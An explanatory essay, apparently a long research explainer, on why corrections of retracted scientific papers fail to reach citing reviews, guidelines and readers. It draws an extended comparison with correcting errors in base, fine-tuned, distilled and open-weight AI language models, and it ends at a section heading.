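# Why corrections fail to propagate, from retracted papers to deployed AI models

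## What has to happen before a correction reaches a user?

A retraction is a journal's formal statement that readers should no longer rely on a paper it has published. Retractions often repair the scientific record only partly. Much of the *dependent work* (the reviews, guidelines, papers and patents that used the faulty paper as evidence) stays unchanged, and new papers keep citing the retracted one. Developers of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a similar problem. A model can give the same wrong answer to many people. By the time its developer has a fix, others may have copied the model, altered it, trained new models on its outputs or pasted its answers into their own texts. Fixing the original model does not by itself correct any of these.

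### How a journal corrects a paper

Many medical journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), and journals in all fields draw on guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). Both bodies leave the decision about a paper to its journal. Someone reports a problem to the editor, who investigates, sometimes with help from the authors' university, and then chooses among several kinds of notice.

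A *correction* repairs an error that doesn't invalidate the paper's conclusions. Under ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*, the journal publishes a notice that details the changes, posts a new version and archives the old ones. If the error invalidates the conclusions, or if the authors fabricated data or plagiarised, the journal usually retracts the paper. If the error was an honest mistake and the underlying science still seems valid, the journal can retract the paper and republish a corrected version.

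An *expression of concern* is a journal's warning that a paper may be unreliable, issued while the matter is unresolved. These warnings are fairly new; the US National Library of Medicine began indexing them in 2004, according to the Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature*. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE now advises journals to publish one when a credible concern will take several months or so to settle. The journal may later correct the paper, retract it or clear it. The warning may also remain in place because nobody can establish what happened.

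According to Cambridge University Press' *Corrections, retractions and removals*, the journal's editors normally decide on corrections and retractions, and the publisher steps in only in rare circumstances, such as when the journal has closed and no editor is left. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* says that the authors should preferably sign the retraction, but the editor can sign alone if they won't. The retracted paper then stays public under a label. Publishers remove the text only in rare cases, such as court orders or risks to privacy or public health.

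A retraction withdraws support from a paper without necessarily showing that it is false. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism and duplicate publication, even though the findings may be accurate. PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, doesn't separate honest error from misconduct in its labels, as NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed* explains.

### How a language model is made, and where its answers come from

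A developer trains a language model by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge amount of text. After each guess, software slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called *weights*, to make the right word more likely. The weights determine how the model behaves. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems. What the model has learned about a drug, for example, is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, so the developer can't just delete an incorrect claim. With *model editing*, developers try to change the model's answer to a particular question without retraining the whole model. With *unlearning*, they try to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data.

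*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. So most people who want a model for a special purpose take an existing one, the *base model*, and train it further on a smaller set of texts, such as medical records or legal filings. The resulting *fine-tuned version* starts with all of the base model's weights and mistakes. To make a *distilled model*, a developer collects answers from an existing model, the *teacher*, and trains another model on them. The two need not share any weights, but the teacher's wrong answers can become training data for the distilled model. Both kinds are *derived models*.

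Models also differ in who holds the weights. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can change it for everyone. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, keep them and alter them. A *recall* is an attempt to get back, disable or replace a product that has already reached its users, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary models.

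A model can answer from its weights alone, or from a document that the software looks up when the user asks. Answers from the weights reflect the training text, so a retraction published afterwards has no effect on them until somebody changes the weights. The retraction can improve an answer based on a looked-up document the same day, if the copy that the software finds carries the notice and the model takes account of it.

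Retracted papers get into training text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that a search of peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, found about one in three of 38,422 retracted papers, though their presence doesn't show that any model repeats their claims. Labeling retracted papers may not help much. Wikipedia's editors can flag a citation as retracted for human readers, but *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) raises the concern, without testing it, that a model trained on the flagged page will still absorb the finding. Looking a paper up can fail too. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), models often justified a wrong answer of "not retracted" by noting that the title and abstract they were given mentioned no retraction.

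### The steps

Between the discovery of an error and a user who no longer relies on it, roughly the following has to happen.

1. **Someone finds the error.** This can take years, and copies pile up in the meantime. Schneider, Woods and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science*, describe a 2003 study of two medicines in combination. The retraction came six and a half years later, after more than 100,000 patients had received the treatment.
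2. **Someone with the authority to correct it decides to do so.** Journals have editors for this, although ICMJE allows them to leave errors in old papers alone. The largest machine-learning conferences, where much AI research appears, generally have nobody in that role. According to *Position* (2025), a paper proposing a conference track for refutations, nothing can compel authors there to withdraw even egregiously flawed work.
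3. **They issue a correction notice**, a message saying that something published or released was wrong and what replaces it. For retractions, NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a standard from a US body for library and publishing standards, asks publishers to put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title, watermark the PDF and send the new status to databases in a form that software can read.
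4. **The holders of copies learn of it.** Before digital publishing, libraries kept lists of retracted papers at the reference desk and marked up the printed volumes, as Bakker (2024), in *Introducing the NISO Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)*, recalls. Now the copies are everywhere, and NISO concedes that a publisher may not know where they all are.
5. **The holders act.** Phil Davis, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Secret Life of Retracted Articles* (2012), looked for publicly accessible copies of 1,779 retracted papers outside publishers' own sites and found 321. Only 15 included a retraction statement. The count can't separate people who never heard from people who heard and did nothing, but Davis points out that authors have little incentive to go back years later and swap in a labelled version.
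6. **Those who relied on the copies act in turn.** COPE now counts it as grounds for retraction if a systematic review's conclusions rest on retracted work, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. Somebody still has to raise the matter with the review's own editor. NISO asks publishers to tell those responsible for such works where feasible, and leaves it to them what to do about it.

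A correction to an open-weight model goes through much the same sequence. Suppose a doctor notices that a model gives the wrong dose for a drug. The developer agrees, trains a repaired version and publishes it with a release note. A hospital software firm that fine-tuned the old version has to see the note, decide it matters, and redo its fine-tuning on the new weights. Then the hospitals have to install the firm's updated model.

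### An illustration with made-up numbers

To get a feel for how losses add up, suppose that each of the first five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. This is an illustration; nobody has measured these rates. The chance that a first copy (a review that cites the paper, say, or a downloaded model) ends up corrected is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

If correcting a copy of that copy means repeating all five steps, its chance of being corrected is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If finding the error and deciding to act carry over, only the last three steps have to be repeated, and the chance is about 17%. Correcting 90% of first copies would take about 98% success at every step.

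In practice, the steps aren't independent, partly because all copies of an error share the first three. With the same 80% rates, about half of errors (51%) get as far as a notice, and 64% of their first copies are then corrected. The other errors never get a notice, so none of their copies are corrected. The 33% figure is an average across both groups.

The steps also share causes, most obviously publicity. A notorious error is easier to spot, harder for an editor to ignore and more likely to come to the attention of people holding copies. Schneider and colleagues cite a large study of papers in PubMed, in which only 5.4% of *post-retraction citations* (citations in works that came out after the journal retracted the cited paper) acknowledged the retraction. They also cite a figure of 47.5% for two COVID-19 papers whose retractions made the news. The studies differ in method, so the gap is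 only suggestive evidence that publicity helps. If half of all errors were notorious and passed each step 95% of the time, while the rest were obscure and passed 65% of the time, the average per step would still be 80%. The share of first copies corrected would rise to 44%, but among the obscure errors it would be 12%, and only 1% of copies of copies would be corrected. When the steps share a cause, the overall average can therefore rise even though few copies of obscure errors are corrected.

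Failures can also have a common cause. If a publisher sends out a faulty record, every database and reference manager that draws on it misses the retraction.

The arithmetic also holds only if the error survives each round of copying, which it may not. Early in the pandemic, 236 papers had cited 33 retracted COVID-19 papers, and those 236 had collected 834 citations. These counts measure exposure and give little indication of how many of the later papers repeated anything false. In *Propagation of errors in citation networks*, van der Vet and Nijveen (2016) checked this for one retracted *Nature* paper on cell death. By March 2015, 57 papers had cited it directly, many of them before the retraction, and nearly all repeated its result. Well over a thousand more were connected to it only through other papers, and the ten of these that dealt with the same subject showed no trace of the result.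 This is a single case, but it seems plausible that the error disappears because authors cite a paper for one point and don't repeat the rest.

### Papers and models side by side

Fine-tuning doesn't leave the rest behind in that way, so the comparison between papers and models is inexact here and in several other places.

| Scientific literature | AI models | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
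| Faulty paper | Base model that gives a wrong answer | A paper makes a few claims; a model can answer any number of questions |
| Citing or dependent work | Derived model | An author picks out one claim; a fine-tuned version starts from all the weights |
| PDF saved on someone's computer | Downloaded weights | The PDF only misinforms whoever reads it; the weights keep producing new answers |
| Journal editor | Developer | An editor judges other people's work, a developer its own product |
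| Retraction notice | Release note | A retraction notice identifies one paper; a release note covers a whole new version and may not mention the error |
| Reference list | *Lineage*: the record of which models and datasets went into a model | Journals expect references; someone who fine-tunes a model can leave its lineage out |

Two differences between papers and models probably matter most. One makes corrections harder to spread, and the other makes it easier. The first is that people can copy a model's weights without citing anything. Citation databases are incomplete, but an editor can at least use them to list papers that cite a retracted one. Someone who downloads a model, fine-tunes it and releases it under a new name may leave no such record, and then a developer who wants to warn everyone with a copy can't tell whom to contact.

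The second difference makes hosted models easier to correct. The provider can change the model centrally, and users get the new version without having to learn of the error or do anything. In the illustration, that reduces the steps from five to three (find the error, decide, make the change) and raises the success rate from 33% to 51%. A journal can't change the PDFs on its readers' computers. But a central change doesn't correct answers that people have already copied into their own documents, or distilled models that learned from the old outputs. The advantage also depends on the provider being able to fix the one answer without making others worse.

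## How much are retracted papers still used?

The 80% success rate in the illustration was made up, but there are real data on how often retracted scientific papers are still used. Authors normally cite the papers they rely on, so researchers can count the citations a paper receives after its retraction.

Most retracted papers collect few citations after retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports on a random sample of 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. About half (53%) had been cited by a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such citation and the mean was 5.6, with a single paper accounting for 637 of the 2,210 citations. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026), Mohasel Arjomandi found that just under 0.5% of biomedical papers from 2000 to 2023 cite a paper retracted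 in an earlier year. Papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health did so about as often as the rest (10,872 of roughly 2.3 million).

### What the citing authors write

*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) reports that only 5.4% of post-retraction citations acknowledge the retraction. The study identified 169,434 citations to the 7,813 papers that PubMed listed as retracted in August 2020. Because a citation count doesn't show what the citing authors thought of a paper, Hsiao and Schneider also examined the text around the citations.

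For this they used PubMed Central, a free archive of about two million open-access articles in a format that software can parse. Tags mark each entry in an article's reference list and each place where the text cites it. The software splits the article into sentences and extracts those that contain a citation. Each such sentence (or table cell) is called a *citation context*. Retracted papers had 48,134 citation contexts, including 13,252 post-retraction ones from 9,122 articles.

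Hsiao and Schneider counted a citation as post-retraction only if it appeared after the calendar year of the retraction, to allow for manuscripts already with a journal. This rule still includes citations from some of those manuscripts. For example, an article published in January that cites a paper retracted the previous month counts, even though the article was probably written months earlier.

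They then used three rules to look for acknowledgments:

- The citing sentence contains "error" or a word starting with "retract" or "withdr".
- One of the five sentences before or after it contains a word starting with "retract" or "withdr".
- The article cites the retraction notice together with the paper.

The rules flagged 711 contexts. Hsiao and Schneider checked each one and removed 100 false alarms, such as "withdrawal symptoms" and "neurite retraction" (a neurite is part of a nerve cell). If an article acknowledged the retraction once, they also counted all its other mentions of the same paper, which added 111. In total, they counted 722 of the 13,252 contexts, or 5.4%, as acknowledging the retraction.

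The true figure may be a little higher, because the manual check covered only the contexts that the rules had flagged. It would have missed an author who called a paper "since discredited" but didn't cite the notice. Still, the figures from the smaller studies that Hsiao and Schneider list are mostly close to theirs, such as 5.4% in dentistry and 6.6% in radiation oncology. The large exceptions are notorious papers. The best known is Andrew Wakefield's 1998 *Lancet* paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism, which the journal fully retracted in 2010. Between 2011 and 2018, 72% of the citations to it documented the retraction.

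Writers who knowingly cited a retracted paper were describing related work in 453 of 722 contexts (63%). They mentioned the paper as part of the topic's history, sometimes adding that other evidence had since supported the finding. Another 62 contexts used the paper as an example of problematic science, 40 came from attempts to reproduce it, and 35 were explanations of why a review had left it out. A further 24 were warnings that an earlier review, guideline or paper had included retracted work. Only 20 took something from the retracted paper for use in the new one. These categories are rough, since a second person who classified 100 of the contexts agreed only moderately well with the first. Still, many of these citations are proper and some are hard to avoid, so the right number of post-retraction citations isn't zero.

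Hsiao and Schneider didn't classify the purposes of the 94.6% of post-retraction citations that didn't acknowledge the retraction, but they did compare where citations appear in an article. Before retraction, 24% of citation contexts were in introductions and 7% in methods sections. Afterwards, the shares were 30% and 5%, including the few that acknowledged the retraction. Citations therefore shifted slightly towards background mentions, but authors otherwise seem to cite the papers much as they did before.

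Most citations to retracted papers are probably background mentions. In a discussion at The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), Phil Davis quotes a content analysis by John Budd and colleagues, in which 78% of citations to retracted papers were passing mentions in literature reviews and similar sections. Another 16% were substantive and favourable, typically in the methods, findings or discussion. A passing mention does less damage than a new study built on a false result, but it still implies that the result stands.

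In one serious and much-studied case, a 2005 trial report claimed that omega-3 fatty acids reduce markers of inflammation in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The journal retracted it in 2008 over falsified data. *Retracted scientific paper persists in new citations, study finds* (2021) describes how a team led by Jodi Schneider traced the report's citations through 2019. Of the 112 post-retraction citations that the team could read in context, 96% didn't mention the retraction, and of those, more than 41% described the trial in detail. Hsiao and Schneider add that 23 citations to papers citing the report relied on its information without citing it directly. So an error can spread beyond the papers that cite it directly, which van der Vet and Nijveen didn't see in their *Nature* case.

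Citations to the omega-3 trial also rose after the retraction, which is unusual. Schneider suggests this is likely because it was supposedly the first randomised trial on a question with very little earlier research. Anyone writing about the question had few other trials to cite.

### Does retraction reduce citation?

Total citation counts are a poor guide to whether a paper is used less after retraction, because the periods before and after can differ greatly in length. Retraction Watch's *Top 10 most highly cited retracted papers* (2026) includes papers with more citations after retraction than before. In *Self-correction in science*, Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022) give the example of a paper that *Science* retracted in 2007, two years after publishing it. It had 232 citations before the retraction and 1,192 after it, as of October 2022. Its citations per year fell from roughly 116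 to roughly 80, even though the later total is about five times larger.

*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that 30% of the retracted papers with any citations had more after retraction than before. The median number of post-retraction citations was also higher for papers retracted longer ago: 1 at six months and 23 at 66 months. The review takes this as a sign that retraction didn't reduce citation. But these medians are based on cumulative counts, which would have grown even if the yearly citation rate had fallen sharply.

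Yearly citation rates can also mislead, because citations to any paper rise for the first few years and then decline. If the retraction comes after the peak, it appears to cause a decline that would have happened anyway. If it comes early, the normal rise can hide its effect. In a subgroup of papers retracted within two years of publication, Kühberger and colleagues found that citations rose from 0.62 a year before retraction to 1.53 after it. Citations to similar unretracted papers rose from 0.57 to 5.09 a year.

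The most useful studies compare retracted papers with controls. In *Governing knowledge in the scientific community*, Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012) compared 677 biomedical papers retracted between 1972 and 2006 with the papers published just before and just after each one. After retraction, annual citations fell by 65% relative to these controls. According to the summary in The Scholarly Kitchen, the fall was 50% in the first year and 72% by the tenth.

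Two larger and more recent studies chose their controls from the same journal and year. They report their results in different forms, but it's easy to put them on the same scale. If $R$ is the citation rate of the retracted papers and $C$ that of the controls, the proportional fall is

$$1 - \frac{R_\text{after}/C_\text{after}}{R_\text{before}/C_\text{before}}.$$

The last column below applies this formula to the published averages.

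| Sample | Retracted papers' citations as a multiple of controls', before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühberger and colleagues, over 3,000 papers | 1.25 | 0.41 | 67% |
| The same study, retractions within two years of publication | 1.09 | 0.30 | 72% |
| The same study, later retractions | 1.24 | 0.48 | 61% |
| Mohasel Arjomandi, 11,788 papers, one year after retraction | 1.3 | 0.66 | 49% |
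| The same study, two years after retraction | 1.3 | 0.47 | 64% |

These results are close to those from 2012, including the fall of about half in the first year. The samples all come from biomedicine and probably overlap, so they aren't fully independent. Their agreement is still fairly strong evidence that citations to the average retracted biomedical paper fall by around two thirds.

An earlier comparison by Neale, Dailey and Abrams had found no significant difference in citations between retracted papers and controls. Asked about this at The Scholarly Kitchen, Furman pointed out that they had counted only citations after retraction. Retracted papers start out with more citations than the controls, so even a steep fall can leave the two level. This is a good reason to adjust for the starting point, but it may not fully explain the disagreement, because in the two larger studies retracted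 papers ended up at less than half the controls' rate even without the adjustment.

The starting point is also the weakest part of the controlled studies. A paper that attracts unusual attention early on might fade faster than its neighbours even if nobody retracts it. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) deals with part of this by picking controls with exactly the same number of citations before the retraction. With the starting points equal, the change in the retracted paper minus the change in its control,

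$$(\text{Post}_r - \text{Pre}_r) - (\text{Post}_m - \text{Pre}_m),$$

reduces to $\text{Post}_r - \text{Post}_m$, the difference in later citations. Even this can't separate the notice from the public criticism that sometimes comes before it, which may put authors off by itself.

There is some evidence that authors respond to the reason for a retraction as well as to the label. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) examined about 60,000 papers on subjects close to those of over 1,100 retracted papers. These related papers lost about 6% of their citations relative to controls. The decline occurred only when the retraction cast doubt on the findings, not when the reason was plagiarism or a publisher's mistake, which suggests that at least some authors read the notices.

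### A study that found almost no effect

Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland reached a very different result in a preprint that Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes. They followed 172 clinical trial papers by the Iranian nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. They had reported concerns about all 172 to the journals in 2019. By the time of the study, journals had retracted 23 papers, put expressions of concern on 38 and attached some other notice to 41. The remaining 70 had no notice.

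Citations rose steadily for papers with and without notices, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, and then declined similarly. The researchers found little evidence that any type of notice meaningfully affected citations.

Several differences in design could account for this:

- **The comparison papers.** The 70 papers without a notice are by the same author. If word got around about Asemi's work in general, citations to all 172 papers would have suffered, and comparing one group with another wouldn't reveal it. Kühberger and colleagues cite evidence that a retraction also costs its authors citations to their other papers.
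- **The type of notice.** Of the 102 papers with a notice, 79 had something weaker than a retraction. The controlled studies above measured only retractions.
- **Timing.** The notices came five years after publication on average, about when citations to these papers were peaking anyway. In the 2012 study, half of the retractions came within two years.
- **The kind of paper.** These are all clinical trials, mostly of interest to people who write about the same treatments. The four researchers think that the trials were by then so embedded in the literature and its databases that authors went on citing them regardless.

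The small number of retractions probably isn't enough to explain the result. The 172 papers had more than 10,000 citations, or around 60 each, so a fall of two thirds should be noticeable even in 23 papers, unless most of the retractions are very recent. The delay before retraction doesn't seem to be enough either. In the table, citations still fell 61% for papers retracted more than two years after publication, although many of those were probably retracted within five years.

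Schneider told Retraction Watch that the case study was valuable and its results "sobering", but wasn't convinced that they generalise. The four researchers think they do, because the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. In a comment under the article, they argue that people should treat the finding as general until someone produces evidence that it isn't.

Schneider's doubt fits the evidence better. The spread of journals makes it unlikely that one publisher's poor labelling is to blame, but all 172 papers share an author and a type of study. The requested evidence already exists, at least for retractions, in samples of thousands of papers by many authors. Much less evidence contradicts the 172-paper result for expressions of concern and other notices, and it may well hold widely for them. It also seems plausible that some groups of papers, such as trials that every review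 of a treatment has to consider, continue to be cited whatever the journal does.

Even if a late retraction cuts a paper's citation rate as much as an early one, it prevents fewer citations because more have already happened. Suppose a paper would attract five citations a year for ten years, and retraction cuts that rate by 65%. Retracting it after two years would prevent 26 of the 50 citations, while retracting it after five years would prevent about 16.

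### Why the remaining citations are nearly all silent

The large fall in citations after retraction partly explains why hardly anyone who cites a retracted paper mentions the retraction. Suppose a group of papers would have attracted 100 citations if journals hadn't retracted them. After a 65% fall, 35 remain. If 5.4% of those come with a mention of the retraction, that's about two citations, which leaves 33 without one.

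Most authors who learn of a retraction no longer have a reason to cite the paper, so the count leaves them out but still includes authors who never heard of it. The 5.4% is therefore a poor measure of how many authors knew about the retraction. If everyone behind the 65 missing citations knew, at least 67 out of 100 authors did.

That is probably too generous. Authors often find papers through other papers' reference lists, so when one author drops a citation, a later one may never come across the retracted paper. Some of the 65 will be missing for that reason. But some of the 33 may have known about the retraction and cited the paper without comment.

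If researchers cite retracted papers mainly because they don't know about the retractions, publicity should reduce citations and raise the share that mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider report some support for each. In one analysis of retracted clinical trials, trials in mass retractions with wide media coverage lost more citations than the others. A far larger share of citations to the notorious papers also mention the retraction.

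Wakefield's paper is a partial exception because, according to Kühberger and colleagues, its citations increased from 642 in the 12 years before the full retraction to 867 in the 12 years after. But most authors who cited it in the later period said it had been retracted. An obscure paper with three or four citations a year, none of which mentions the retraction, is far more worrying.

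## What happens to work that relied on a retracted paper?

Most citations to retracted papers are passing mentions, and deleting them would change nothing in the citing work. In medicine, though, some authors use a paper's numbers in their own calculations, which someone has to redo if a journal retracts the paper.

### From a trial to a guideline

A *systematic review* gathers the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents fractures, by a stated method. Many reviews contain one or more *meta-analyses*, which combine the studies' results into a single estimate. In the simplest version, each result $\theta_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, which is larger for more precise studies, and the estimate is the weighted average

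$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\theta_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If study $k$ is faulty, including it has moved the estimate by

$$\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{-k} = \frac{w_k}{\sum_i w_i}\,(\theta_k - \hat\theta_{-k}),$$

where $\hat\theta_{-k}$ is the estimate from all the other studies. So a faulty trial distorts the estimate most when it carries much of the weight and its result is far from the rest. An invented trial that agrees with ten honest ones hardly moves the estimate, but it does make it look more certain than it is.

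The committees that write treatment guidelines often rely on these reviews, and they may cite a review without citing the trials in it. Avenell, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers*, traced one such chain back to trials by a Japanese group around Yoshihiro Sato, many of which journals later retracted over fabrication and other misconduct. A 2006 meta-analysis by Cockayne and colleagues pooled trials of vitamin K, including three from this group. It found 77% lower odds of hip fracture with vitamin K (odds ratio 0.23, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47). Without the three trials, the odds ratio is 0.30 and the interval runs from 0.05 to 1.74, which is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or harm. The 2011 Japanese osteoporosis guideline cited this meta-analysis as its only evidence that vitamin K prevents fractures.

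Retracting the trials changed neither the review nor the guideline. The journal attaches its retraction notice to the trial, while the pooled estimate stays in the review as printed. The guideline cites the review, which has not been retracted, so checking every reference in a guideline may turn up no problem. Cockayne's group published a corrected analysis in 2018, twelve years after the original and seven years after the guideline.

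Corrections like this one are rare. Avenell and colleagues examined 68 reviews, guidelines and clinical trials that cited at least one of 12 trial reports by Sato's group. They judged that 13 reviews and guidelines would probably change their findings without those reports, and couldn't tell for another eight. By November 2018, only Cockayne's group had reassessed its work. Ten of the 12 retractions were more than a year old by then, and the other two were very recent or still to come.

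Some of the damage can't be corrected. Researchers cited the group's results as part of the reason for running eight later randomised trials. The largest assigned 2,919 people to B vitamins or a placebo for two years and found no effect on fractures. That result doesn't depend on Sato's data, but the researchers might have spent the money and the participants' time on something else.

### How often the conclusions change

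Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, measured the effect of removing retracted trials on a much larger scale. For their study, VITALITY, they searched 82,398 citations to 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of the trials. They were able to reproduce the published results of 3,902 meta-analyses from 807 of these reviews, and then reran each analysis without the retracted trials.

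Removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of meta-analyses, so that a treatment that had seemed to help now seemed to harm, or vice versa. It changed the statistical significance in 16.0% and the size of the effect by more than half in 15.7%. These percentages allow for overlap between meta-analyses that share a trial or come from the same review. Some reversals will be trivial, since an estimate can move from just above zero to just below it. Both direction and significance changed in 3.9%. In about 5% of eligible meta-analyses, every study had been retracted.

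Only 312 of the 1,330 retracted trials appeared in any of these meta-analyses. Xu and colleagues say a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, but that average covers only those 312. The average across all 1,330 is about 0.6.

The percentages also don't show how often a conclusion was wrong. It seems best to read VITALITY as measuring how often a conclusion depended on trials that readers have been told not to rely on. Removing a sound trial can also push a borderline result across the threshold for significance, and the study doesn't compare the effect of removing retracted trials with the effect of removing sound ones. If false data were behind most of the changes, changes should be more common where the retraction concerned the data. But in those meta-analyses the direction changed in 8.5% and the significance in 15.7%, almost exactly the overall rates. The rates printed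 for the remaining meta-analyses are identical to those for a different subgroup, down to the confidence intervals, so they may be a copying error, but the overall rates imply that the true ones can't be far off.

In 68 of the reviews, the change was large enough for Xu and colleagues to call the conclusion distorted. They found 157 guideline documents, including consensus and position statements, that used evidence from these 68. The recommendations in those documents are not necessarily wrong. For example, a 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery drew on a review that compared two anti-nausea drugs. Without the retracted trials the comparison reverses, but the guideline didn't use that comparison. A 2019 guideline advised against offering a class of fertility drugs on its own, citing a review of four trials. Without the retracted one, the estimate for one outcome moves from 0.4 fewer mature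 egg follicles to 0.2 more. The number of follicles is only an indirect guide to the chance of pregnancy, so the advice may still be right. The search probably missed many affected documents, because it covered only guidelines in English and left out any that cited a retracted trial directly.

### Why another study found little effect

In *What difference might retractions make?*, Fanelli, Wong and Moher (2021) also recalculated 50 meta-analyses, leaving out the retracted study in each, and found little effect on average. Estimates that included the retracted study were 98.6% as large as those without it. In 48 of the 50 cases, the new estimate lay within the original confidence interval.

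A third study, published by Graña Possamai and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, helps to reconcile the two. They recalculated 166 meta-analyses from 50 systematic reviews in 25 leading general medical journals. CRESS, their French research centre, has summarised the results.

| | Xu and colleagues | CRESS | Fanelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analyses recalculated | 3,902 | 166 | 50 |
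| New estimate within the original confidence interval | – | 96% | 96% |
| Statistical significance changed | 16.0% | 11% | – |
| Effect changed by about half or more | 15.7% | 19% | – |
| Direction reversed | 8.4% | – | – |

The *JAMA Internal Medicine* results match Fanelli's on the measure they share and are fairly close to VITALITY's on the others. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what each team chose to measure. A new estimate can easily stay within the original confidence interval, especially in a small meta-analysis with a wide interval. The vitamin K analysis does so, since its new estimate of 0.30 is between 0.12 and 0.47, even though the evidence of a benefit disappears. Statistical significance can instead exaggerate the effect of a retraction, because a tiny change can push a result across the threshold.

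Fanelli's 98.6% is also an average of ratios that ranged from 48% to 270%, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out. Half of the retractions were unrelated to data, methods or results. When a retraction did concern these, including the study tended to inflate the estimate (a mean of 106.8%, against 90.9% for the rest), although removing two outliers cut this difference by more than half.

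The samples also differ in how many retracted studies each meta-analysis contained. All but one of Fanelli's meta-analyses contained a single retracted study, while 15% of those in VITALITY contained two or more. Xu and colleagues also found that the odds of a reversal were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses with 10 studies as in those with 20 or more. Fanelli and colleagues saw no such pattern, but 50 meta-analyses are probably too few to show it.

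In the *JAMA Internal Medicine* study of reviews in leading journals, removing the retracted studies would have changed the findings in the abstract in a clinically meaningful way for 14% of the reviews. This may be the most useful single figure because it doesn't depend on a statistical threshold.

The three studies also seem to differ on how often reviewers could have known about a retraction. In the *JAMA Internal Medicine* study, 74% of the reviews came out before the retraction. In VITALITY, 62% appeared before any of their trials had been retracted. But Fanelli and colleagues report that in 68% of the 229 meta-analyses that cited a retracted paper for any purpose, the retraction was already at least a year old. Their sampling probably explains most of this difference. They looked at meta-analyses from 2013 to 2016 and papers retracted by December 2016, so their sample couldn't include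 a 2015 meta-analysis of a trial retracted in 2019. With a longer follow-up, most affected reviews predate the retraction. More careful checking by the reviewers wouldn't have helped in those cases, and the only remedy is to correct the reviews afterward.

### What happens when someone tells the authors

*Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, by Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, describes an experiment in writing to authors whose work relied on retracted trials. The researchers started with 27 retracted trials by Sato's group and found 88 reviews and guidelines that had relied on them without acknowledging the retractions. They judged that the findings of 45 would probably change without the trials, 39 of them substantially. This share is far higher than in the general studies because there was little other research on the same patients and Sato's group had often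 published several similar trials.

The researchers used a *factorial* design, randomising each publication twice to test two things at once. The first randomisation determined whether they emailed only the contact author or up to three authors, and the second determined whether the journal's editor got a copy. Each email listed the retracted trials and included a copy of the review with those trials highlighted. The researchers asked whether the authors thought any action was needed. If nobody replied, they wrote again, up to three times in all.

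Two of the 88 publications dropped out before the emails were sent, one because its journal retracted it and one because its authors updated it. For the remaining 86:

- The researchers received a reply about 44 (51%). Writing to up to three authors raised the reply rate from 40% to 63%, while copying in the editor made no difference.
- After a year, nine had published some kind of correction: five letters, three notices and one retraction. The two dealt with beforehand are not among the nine.
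- In five of the nine cases, the original publication had no link to the letter or notice, so someone reading the review still wouldn't know.

Emailing more people didn't increase corrections, but this is weak evidence, because with only nine corrections in total, even a split of six to three could easily be chance. Every group in the experiment received an email, so we can't tell how many of the nine would have happened anyway. Probably few would have, since none of the replies mentioned a correction already under way. For comparison, Kataoka and colleagues (2022) found that eight of 148 reviews and guidelines had been corrected after trials they included were retracted. Avenell's emails had prompted three of those corrections.

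The replies partly explain why so little happened. For 35 of the 44 publications, the authors planned to do nothing or didn't make clear what they would do. For four, the contact authors asked what they should do, and the researchers could only answer that there was no official guidance and that the authors might consider publishing a notice. (COPE's current guidelines do cover such reviews.) For 12 publications, the authors replied that the retracted trials made little or no difference, though the researchers had judged the effect on three of these to be substantial. Others replied that their paper was too old to bother with or that they had no resources for a new analysis. The contact author for one guideline, which had over 1,500 citations, including 37 in other guidelines, asked to be taken off the mailing list. For four publications, the authors had already known about retractions and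 hadn't told their readers.

Authors who were emailed weren't noticeably more likely to act when their publication's findings would probably change. They published something for five of those 44 publications and for four of the other 42.

In the made-up illustration, 80% of people who learned of a correction acted on it. Here, action was taken for seven of the 44 publications with a reply, or 16%. That figure comes from work on one research group's trials, and the emails were unsolicited and deliberately left out the researchers' own view of how much the findings would change. A publisher who sent a recalculated result might do better. But the automatic alerts that people often propose would contain less detail than these emails, and I see little reason to expect them to do better.

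Avenell and colleagues conclude that affected publications should carry a visible mark until their authors resolve the problem. Publishers could add this mark without waiting for the authors, but would first have to know which publications are affected.

### When the dependence is written down

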